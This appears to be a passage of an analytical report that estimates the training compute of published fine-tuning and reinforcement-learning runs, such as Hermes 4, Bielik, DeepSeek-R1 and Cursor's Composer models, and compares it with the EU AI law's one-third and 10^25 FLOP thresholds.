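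Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 problems and found that training on all of them was not substantially better than training on the best 1,000. Training on the full set takes roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still far below the thresholds in these laws.

Other small projects used similar amounts of compute. *m1* (2025) reports medical fine-tunes that took minutes on 8 H100s for a 7-billion-parameter model and a few hours on 16 H100s for a 32-billion-parameter one. Five hours at full speed on the larger cluster would be 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. *EmbGen* (2026), a study of how to turn a body of documents into training questions, involved 54 runs of 5 or 20 million tokens. Together they took about 70 hours on eight A100s, which cannot have exceeded 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A research group can thus do all the fine-tuning for a project, including repeat runs, with less than a fiftieth of even the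 EU's lowest fallback threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Hermes 4 is a supervised fine-tune on a much larger scale. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, started from the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, and trained it on 56 billion tokens. Their dataset held 19 billion, so the model saw each example about three times. The total is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (56 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

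The team used 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. The fine-tune took 0.37 per cent of the roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to pretrain the base model. This implies that the chips ran at a little under a quarter of their peak speed, which is plausible. The fine-tune would have needed about 90 times as much compute to reach a third of the pretraining total.

Since that base is far above 10^25, the cumulative count is the natural one to compare, and generating private training data may count toward it. Models wrote most of Hermes 4's examples. If a model as large as the base had written all 19 billion tokens, generating them would have taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used for the fine-tuning. The real figure could be several times larger because the team also discarded answers that failed its checks, but it would have to be hundreds of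 times larger to change the result.

Fine-tunes on this scale are fairly new. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), on the previous model in the series, reports 2,086 hours of chip time for supervised training on the same 405-billion-parameter base. At an H100's peak speed, that would be at most 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so compute for this stage grew at least eighteenfold in about a year. Given that growth, the Commission's remark that it set its criterion with larger future modifications in mind seems fair, although another increase of the same size would still leave the series below a third of the base model's training compute.

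*Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, describes a longer recipe for the same base model. Supervised fine-tuning was followed by preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The usual method also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which raises the compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The final stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

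Ai2 used 256 chips in parallel and ended the last stage early because it ran short of compute. If the chips were H100s running at peak speed for a month, they would have done 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.8 per cent of the base model's pretraining compute. To use a third of that pretraining compute, the same cluster would need 18 months at peak speed, or almost four years at 40 per cent utilisation.

### A third of the compute means a third of the tokens

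Teknium and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 on the same 56 billion tokens. That run took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of what the 405-billion model needed. Yet both runs used 0.37 per cent of their base's compute, because the parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison:

(6 × P × fine-tuning tokens) / (6 × P × pretraining tokens) = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

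So when a modifier trains all the parameters and keeps the architecture unchanged, the EU's one-third criterion depends on how much text the model is trained on, not on P. The threshold for any Llama 3.1 model is 5 trillion tokens, whether it has 8 billion or 405 billion parameters. For a base model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the threshold is 12 trillion. That is more than two hundred times what Hermes 4 used and nearly as much as Meta used for the first two stages of CWM, its coding model.

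Tokens here means tokens processed, so a dataset that the model goes through three times counts three times. Some projects also break the assumption that a token costs the same in fine-tuning as it did in pretraining:

- *Very long texts.* At lengths where attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model, each token costs twice as much, so a base pretrained on short texts reaches a third at a sixth of its pretraining tokens.
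- *Text the model wrote itself.* Under the cumulative count, generating a private token adds two operations per parameter to the six for training on it. If the model writes everything it learns from and nothing goes to waste, the line falls to a quarter of the pretraining tokens.
- *A model that has grown.* Some developers add layers before they train further, and the larger model costs more per token than the base did.

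None of these is unusual. But a project that uses only a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold will stay below it in all of these cases, so the token ratio alone is enough for ordinary supervised fine-tunes.

### Continued pretraining

Token counts start to rise with continued pretraining. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with 47.9 billion tokens. That took 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.32 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the base model, which is a smaller share than Hermes 4's.

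Training stopped there because Estonian text was scarce, and for a small language the supply of text sets a much lower limit than the law does. The main training mixture contained only 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, all that remained of a national collection after cleaning. Most of the rest was English, code and mathematics, which the team included so that the model would keep its existing abilities. In early tests, going through the Estonian text more than once took much more compute and brought only marginal gains. To reach 5 trillion tokens with Estonian alone, a developer would have to repeat the cleaned collection about 580 times.

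Training on languages with even less written material takes less compute. *Sunflower* (2025), a report on models for Ugandan languages, describes continued pretraining of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that took around 8 hours on eight H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 for this work, so the total was at most 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, enough to train on about 1.2 billion tokens. Even if the base model had been pretrained on only a trillion tokens, which would be very few for its size, this would be at most 0.12 per cent of its pretraining compute.

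Polish has far more text, and the largest of these language projects is Polish. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik 11B v3*, started from Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model. They copied its 32 layers, removed some where the two copies met, and joined the rest into a 50-layer model with about 11 billion parameters. They report training it on 1.1 trillion tokens, five times as many as for the previous version, in 32 languages. The 6PD formula gives 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

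The published settings don't quite match this. A run of 270,000 steps, each with 256 texts of 8,192 tokens, processes 566 billion tokens, or slightly more after allowing for longer texts towards the end. That puts the total at about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A batch size that changed during training might explain the gap. A twofold difference in the token count changes the compute estimate by the same factor, which can determine whether regulation applies.

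The Polish model Bielik may have crossed the one-third threshold. Because it is larger than its base, Mistral 7B, each token took 11/7 as much compute as in Mistral's pretraining, so Bielik would reach the threshold with about 21 per cent of Mistral's token count rather than 33 per cent. If Bielik trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, it used more than a third of Mistral's compute provided Mistral trained on fewer than 5.2 trillion. If Bielik trained on 566 billion, Mistral's total would have to be below 2.7 trillion. If a modifier could not estimate Mistral's compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and Bielik exceeds it with either token count.

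So a language project not aimed at competing at the frontier came close to the EU's criterion, and may have met it, by training an old, small base model on a trillion tokens. In absolute terms, its compute was still modest compared with that of Cursor's coding model Composer, which also began as continued pretraining of an open model.

The compute needed to train on a given text also depends on the model's vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens it splits text into. Mistral's vocabulary needed 3.22 tokens per word on a sample of formal Polish. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), a later paper from the Bielik team, describes a version with a Polish vocabulary that needs 1.62. Switching took 20 billion tokens of further training, at most 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP for the 11-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, training on the same Polish text takes about half as much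 compute. Two companies could therefore train a model on the same million Polish books and report totals that differ by a factor of two, only because one of them changed the vocabulary first.

### Which bases are easiest to exceed

The one-third threshold is easiest to exceed when the original model was trained on few tokens, because what matters is the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens. The 24-billion-parameter model in *Gaperon* was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so a modifier passes a third of that at 667 billion. Bielik's stated 1.1 trillion tokens would come to 55 per cent of that model's pretraining but only 7 per cent of a Llama 3.1 model's. Most open-weight developers now train small models on far more than 2 trillion tokens, which raises the threshold for anyone who modifies them.

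Gaperon-24B is also a rare case where both ways of measuring compute agree almost exactly. The 6PD formula gives 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for its pretraining, and the 211,000 H100-hours it used, at 39 per cent utilisation, give the same figure.

A base model with fewer parameters takes less compute per token, but the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold stays the same. The threshold is five trillion tokens for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, but reaching it takes fifty times as much compute for the larger model. The table gives the threshold for several base models. *Apertus* (2025), published by the model's developers, reports a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 7 per cent above what 6PD gives. The table's Apertus figure starts from that reported total.

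| Base model | Pretraining tokens | A third, in tokens | A third, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B | 4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| Gaperon-24B | 2 trillion | 667 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model | 36 trillion | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
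| Llama 3.1 405B | 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The lowest threshold under the one-third criterion is probably 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train a base model just above the Commission's 10^23 FLOP line. The smallest Gaperon model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, used only 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the criterion probably doesn't apply to it. Hermes 4's 70-billion-parameter run used about 70 per cent of that lowest threshold, and its 405-billion-parameter run used four times the threshold. Both runs were far below the thresholds for their own base models, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

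The next table lists the jobs in order. Its last column compares 10^25 with each fine-tune's compute, excluding the base model's training. The shares for *s1* and *Sunflower* are upper limits that assume the base models were pretrained on at least a trillion tokens.

| Workload | FLOP | Share of the base's compute | 10^25 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for Llama 3.1 70B, 10 million tokens | 2.8 × 10^18 | 0.00004% | 3.6 million |
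| *s1*, 32 billion parameters, 23.5 million tokens | 4.5 × 10^18 | Under 0.003% | 2.2 million |
| Full training of Kimi K2, 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^19 | 0.0006% | 520,000 |
| Adapter for Llama 3.1 70B, 180 million tokens of clinical examples | 5.0 × 10^19 | 0.0008% | 200,000 |
| *Sunflower*, 32 billion parameters, Ugandan languages | At most 2.3 × 10^20 | At most 0.12% | At least 44,000 |
| *EstLLM*, 8 billion parameters, Estonian | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.32% | 4,300 |
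| Hermes 4, 70 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.37% | 430 |
| Bielik 11B v3, Polish and other languages | 3.7 to 7.3 × 10^22 | Depends on Mistral 7B's token count | 140 to 270 |
| A third of Gaperon-24B's pretraining | 9.6 × 10^22 | 33% | 100 |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.37% | 73 |
| A third of Kimi K2's pretraining | 1.0 × 10^24 | 33% | 10 |

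## How much compute does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning use?

The largest reinforcement-learning runs with published chip time used between 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, typically a few per cent of the compute used to pretrain their base models. These totals are less certain than those for supervised fine-tunes because the model generates its own training text, so nobody knows the number of tokens in advance, and because the chips sit idle for much of the run.

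### One training step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually full details of how it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on its own base model, V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step went roughly like this:

1. The model attempts 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 rollouts.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution.
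3. Each score is compared with the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, those four get +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58.
4. The rollouts go through the model again, this time with a backward pass, and the update makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely.

A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, also processes the rollouts so that training can penalise the model for diverging too far from this copy. DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

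If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even though generating the attempts used compute.

### The cost of each token

Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter. Reading it with the reference model takes two more, and training on it takes the usual six. The total is therefore

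C ≈ P × (2G + 2R + 6T)

where G is the number of tokens the model writes or reads while making rollouts, R is the number the reference model reads, and T is the number it trains on. If a developer trains on every token and uses no reference model, each token costs 8P, a third more than in supervised fine-tuning. With a reference model, it costs 10P. An adapter lowers the training part from 6P to 4P, so it saves only a quarter of the 8P total.

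Discarding rollouts raises generation's share of the compute. If the developer trains on a third of the tokens, generation takes as much compute as training. If it trains on a tenth, each token it keeps takes 26P, of which generation accounts for 20P. Developers normally discard some rollouts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) dropped questions on which every attempt got the same score, and stopped reusing a question once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time. Both changes improved the final model.

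Agentic tasks add tokens that the model processes but doesn't generate. A coding agent might run a command, read a thousand lines of output, and then write one line. Each token of that command output needs a forward pass during the rollout, and normally another forward pass and a backward pass in the update, even though the model isn't trained to predict it.

Software can also waste a lot of compute by reprocessing earlier tokens. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. The chips process 50,000 tokens if they store their intermediate results between turns, but almost 1.3 million if they reprocess the whole history every turn.

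Two research projects show how much more chip time agent rollouts take than short answers. *CERO* (2026) generated 256,000 short answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on them in about 36 chip-hours, or half a second of chip time per answer. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information over many turns. Its 12,800 rollouts took about 1,536 chip-hours, or more than seven minutes of chip time each. The model was six times larger, but each rollout took over 800 times as much chip time. The chips may differ, but not by enough to explain that gap.

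### Why chip-hours overstate the compute

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assume chip utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. An hour of chip time therefore probably contains about half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. The appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent, which the runs below suggest is more accurate.

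The main reason is that a model writes one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic it then does with them. Writing many rollouts at once lets them share each fetch, but the rollouts finish at different times. If the system waits for the longest one before it updates the model, most of the chips are idle towards the end.

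When the American company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-3, it sent new parameters to the chips while they were still partway through their rollouts, instead of waiting for the rollouts to finish. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step took more than twice as long without this. Two companies could therefore do the same training and report chip-hours that differ by a factor of two because of scheduling.

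Khatri and colleagues write that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model, V3. That figure is a ratio of chip-hours, about 100,000 for R1-Zero against 2.66 million for V3. The share measured in operations is almost certainly smaller.

### DeepSeek-R1

The final model, R1, took more than the R1-Zero run. DeepSeek reports 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating supervised training data and 41,000 for R1 itself, for a total of 147,000. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Taking the 16-bit peak:

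147,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × U ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 × U

Pretraining V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Utilisation | R1's training on top of V3 (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10^22 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.2% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gave a much higher early estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the R1-Zero stage alone, about a fifth of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek had not yet published how many rollouts it used, so Epoch AI used the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work: 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each for 8,000 steps, or 524 million rollouts. DeepSeek later disclosed 512 rollouts per step for 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million, about a hundred times fewer. Epoch AI had warned that these settings were the estimate's biggest source of uncertainty.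 Even at full speed, R1-Zero's chips could not have done 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in the 101,000 chip-hours they ran.

The same method gives a very different total with the disclosed numbers. Epoch AI estimates from DeepSeek's charts that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens, which means the model generated around 21 billion tokens. At that length, the heavy attention compute in V3's design doubles the compute needed to generate each token to 4P. Adding 2P for the reference model and 6P for training gives 12P per token, or 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP in total.

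That implies a utilisation of only 2.6 per cent. The answers became longer late in the run, after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so the real total is probably higher. But even if the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, utilisation would be about 6 per cent. If the other stages ran at similar speeds, all of R1's additional training took between 1.4 × 10^22 and 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or at most about one per cent of V3's pretraining.

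Estimates for one of the best-documented runs range from 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on what information the estimator had. A modifier that knew only the chip-hours could not estimate the run's compute within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, but it could still show that the run fell below the one-third threshold. Even at the full 16-bit peak, 147,000 chip-hours comes to less than half of the 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP an outsider would need to reach that threshold.

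### Other large runs

MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips for three weeks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a rental cost of $534,700, consistent with about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. At 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours amount to 4.6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Before M1's reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued the base model's pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at least eleven times as much as the reinforcement learning. The EU's one-third threshold doesn't apply to MiniMax, because it was modifying its own model. An outside company that did the same would have passed the threshold unless MiniMax had originally trained the base model on at least 22.5 trillion tokens.

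Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from another company's model, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that the reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours, which it estimates at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 30 per cent utilisation. Denain and Wu's range for utilisation would give 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.3 per cent of the base model's pretraining compute. Nvidia used nearly as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek, but its base model had taken eleven times as much compute to pretrain.

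Prime Intellect is also a downstream modifier, since it built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 12 billion active parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each reinforcement learning step used 256 questions with 16 attempts each and took about 1,500 seconds on 480 H200s, or 200 chip-hours. About three quarters of the chips generated the attempts, and the rest updated the model.

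If all 4,096 rollouts had run to the limit of 65,536 tokens, a step would have taken 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP without attention, or about 5.2 × 10^19 with it. The larger figure is only about 7 per cent of what the chips could have done at their peak. Most rollouts were shorter, but the team also used compute on some that it discarded.

The whole project took two months, including supervised training and experiments, so there was time for at most about 3,500 reinforcement-learning steps. Even on those generous assumptions, the reinforcement learning would have used 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The first supervised stage, on 217 billion tokens, added 1.6 × 10^22. The model could have met the one-third criterion only if Z.ai had pretrained the base on fewer than roughly 8 trillion tokens, about half the number Meta used for Llama 3.1.

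The largest run for its model's size was part of a study by Khatri and colleagues of how reinforcement learning scales. The study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including 100,000 hours for one run on a model with only 8 billion parameters. At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, that run took 4.5 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This would be between 6 and 25 per cent of the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP needed to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Most of the remaining 300,000 hours were used to compare methods, which the Commission's count excludes.

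| Run | Chip-hours | FLOP at 5 to 20% utilisation | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 (H800) | 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.8 to 3.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 (H100) | 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.07 to 0.3% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 (H800) | 4.6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 2 to 9% of the continued pretraining alone |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 100,000 (GB200) | 4.5 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 to 25% if pretrained on 15 trillion tokens |

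All four ranges would be lower if utilisation was as low as it seems to have been for R1-Zero. But most of each range lies above 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the EU's fallback threshold for modifying an ordinary model whose compute is unknown.

### Small runs

Most reinforcement learning uses much less compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with reinforcement learning for only 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, Epoch AI estimates that this took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The estimate counts six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out generating the attempts, and including generation would bring it to about 5 × 10^19. Microsoft needed so little partly because it had first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

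*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a project that used little of its chip time for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for the released version took 763 H200-hours over 40 steps, compared with about 25,000 hours for the main phase of continued pretraining and 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a company trains an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, with 64 questions per step, 8 attempts per question and 2,000 tokens per attempt. The model generates about 205 million tokens. At 6P FLOP per token, with no reference model, the total is 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about twice as much as the supervised *s1* run on 1,000 worked problems.

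*PocketRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090. Running for a month at its 16-bit peak of roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that card would complete about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a sixtieth of the lowest EU fallback threshold.

### Has reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning at the largest laboratories may have used enough compute to trigger AI regulation. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company, but he expected it to reach hundreds of millions of dollars and then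 billions.

OpenAI showed a chart in which o3, its second major reasoning model, used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reinforcement-learning compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

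xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the strongest public statement in *Grok 4* (July 2025), which says the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports a tenfold increase over Grok 3.

xAI did not publish a FLOP total, and "scale" could refer to the number of chips, the chip-hours or the operations. If the two stages took equal chip-hours, Denain and Wu's ranges put reinforcement learning at anywhere from 14 to 133 per cent of the pretraining FLOP, with about half as a middle estimate. An outsider who added that much to somebody else's model would probably be over the EU's one-third threshold. For xAI, the reinforcement learning simply adds to Grok 4's own total.

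Disclosures from 2026 support the same conclusion but include few absolute numbers. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cites a statement by Cursor, a coding-software company, that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. In December, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so reinforcement learning for those models must also have taken less than that.

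In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to pretraining in early 2023, when the resources required were putting pretraining out of most researchers' reach. This seems right for frontier models, but the gap between the smallest and largest runs has become enormous, and a hobbyist can still run a small job on one graphics card.

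### Does more reinforcement learning keep paying?

It does for a while, and then a given method runs into a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tested this by holding back 1,000 maths problems and measuring how often the model solved them as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

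When B is 2, close to the value for their best method, a model reaches half of the total gain after M units of compute, 90 per cent after three times as much, and 99 per cent after ten times as much. Another tenfold increase adds less than one per cent of the gain. The curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to pretraining have no such ceiling.

The curve predicted larger runs well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of the 8-billion-parameter run, and it closely matched the next 50,000 hours. Three repeated runs of the same method had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

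However, the ceiling depends on the method and the model. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it, but slowed early progress. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer near the ceiling would do better to change the method or the model than to keep training. The study covered mainly maths, with some code, so the numbers may not apply to agents that work on a task for hours.

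Other evidence suggests that many models are still well below their ceilings. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training, and xAI reported smooth gains throughout Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. It also estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Both findings come from a period when post-training was a tiny part of total training compute, so tripling it added little compute.

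*How well does RL scale* makes the sceptical case, arguing that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens per answer. On this view, much of the benefit comes from teaching the model to think for longer, and users pay for that extra thinking every time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. These arguments can both be true, and a company deciding whether to pay for more reinforcement learning still has to compare its cost with the cost of longer answers.

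None of these studies identifies a share of pretraining compute beyond which reinforcement learning stops working. The run on the 8-billion-parameter model may have used a quarter as much compute as pretraining without becoming unstable. Supplying enough useful problems looks harder than keeping training stable. At 8P per token, a modifier reaches a third of the base model's compute once its rollouts contain a quarter as many tokens as the pretraining data. For DeepSeek's V3, that is 3.7 trillion tokens, around a hundred times as many as R1-Zero generated. If rollout generation turns out not to count legally, the rollouts would need to contain a third as many tokens as the pretraining data.

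DeepSeek had about 80,000 problems in maths, code, science and logic. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have had to try each problem about 4,600 times to reach 3.7 trillion tokens, and it would have stopped learning from most of them long before that. Agent tasks make that total easier to reach. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens, 37 million attempts would be enough, or 37 attempts at each of a million varied tasks. Software companies can easily collect tasks like these because their customers' code comes with tests that can score the attempts.

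## Has any fine-tune crossed the lines?

At least one company appears to have passed both EU thresholds by fine-tuning. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released the coding models Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. It built both on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. By its own figures, Cursor used three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as Moonshot had used to train Kimi K2.5, and nearly six times as much to train Composer 2.5.

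Cursor disclosed the first of these figures only after its base model had been identified. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March without naming that model, and Moonshot employees worked out that it was theirs, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor then confirmed this, and one of its employees, Lee Robinson, explained roughly how much of the work had been Moonshot's.

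### How Cursor trained the models

Cursor chose K2.5 after testing several base models on its own code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two further stages of training. The first was continued pretraining on text that was mostly code. Most of this stage used texts of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase at 256,000 tokens came next, then a brief round of supervised fine-tuning.

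Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, describes this first stage as "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The main text of the technical report gives no total in tokens or FLOP.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on all the model's parameters. The model attempted each task several times inside a close copy of Cursor's product, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor scored the attempts and never reused a task. An attempt could run very long because the model learned to summarise its work whenever its context window filled up and continue from the summary.

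*Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor started again from the same K2.5 weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. During training, the model had begun to solve most of its problems, so it needed harder ones. Cursor made some of the harder ones by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests scored the result. A company that can make tasks this way is much less likely to run out of useful training problems.

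### How much compute the base model took

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. To make K2.5, it took a version of K2 from near the end of that run and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), its technical report. The model still has 32 billion active parameters, so the second run took

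6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^24. A further 700 billion tokens of long documents and videos add 1.3 × 10^23, bringing it to 6.0 × 10^24. Even if attention over those long texts tripled that stage's compute, the total would be 6.3 × 10^24. Moonshot also trained the part of the model that processes images, which took less than half a per cent of the total. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

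K2.5 is therefore below 10^25 FLOP, and a third of its training compute is 2.0 × 10^24.

### What Cursor's figures imply

Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports Robinson as saying that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model and three quarters from Cursor. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying a quarter of the *pretraining*. If that were literally true, Cursor would have continued K2.5's pretraining on more than 90 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe for a mixture made mostly of code. Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the added training "a 4x scale-up". He did not say what grew fourfold, but if he meant total compute relative to the base, his figure matches Robinson's.

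Cursor published a chart breaking down the compute used for Composer 2.5. The chart's caption, on Cursor's product page *Composer*, attributes 85 per cent of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. The other two bars show 7.5 per cent each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, according to Build Fast with AI and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*.

If the base model accounts for a share s of the total compute, the total is the base model's compute divided by s, and Cursor's compute is the total minus the base model's.

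| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share | 25% | 15% |
| Base model's compute (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's compute against a third of the base's | 9 times | 17 times |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

The comparison with the one-third criterion follows from the shares alone, so an error in the estimate for K2.5 wouldn't affect it. An error could change the comparison with 10^25 FLOP, but it would have to be large. Composer 2's total would fall below 10^25 only if K2.5 had taken less than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2 alone took more than that.

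One outside estimate is higher. The post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026) equates Composer 2.5's compute budget with pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, which is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6PD formula.

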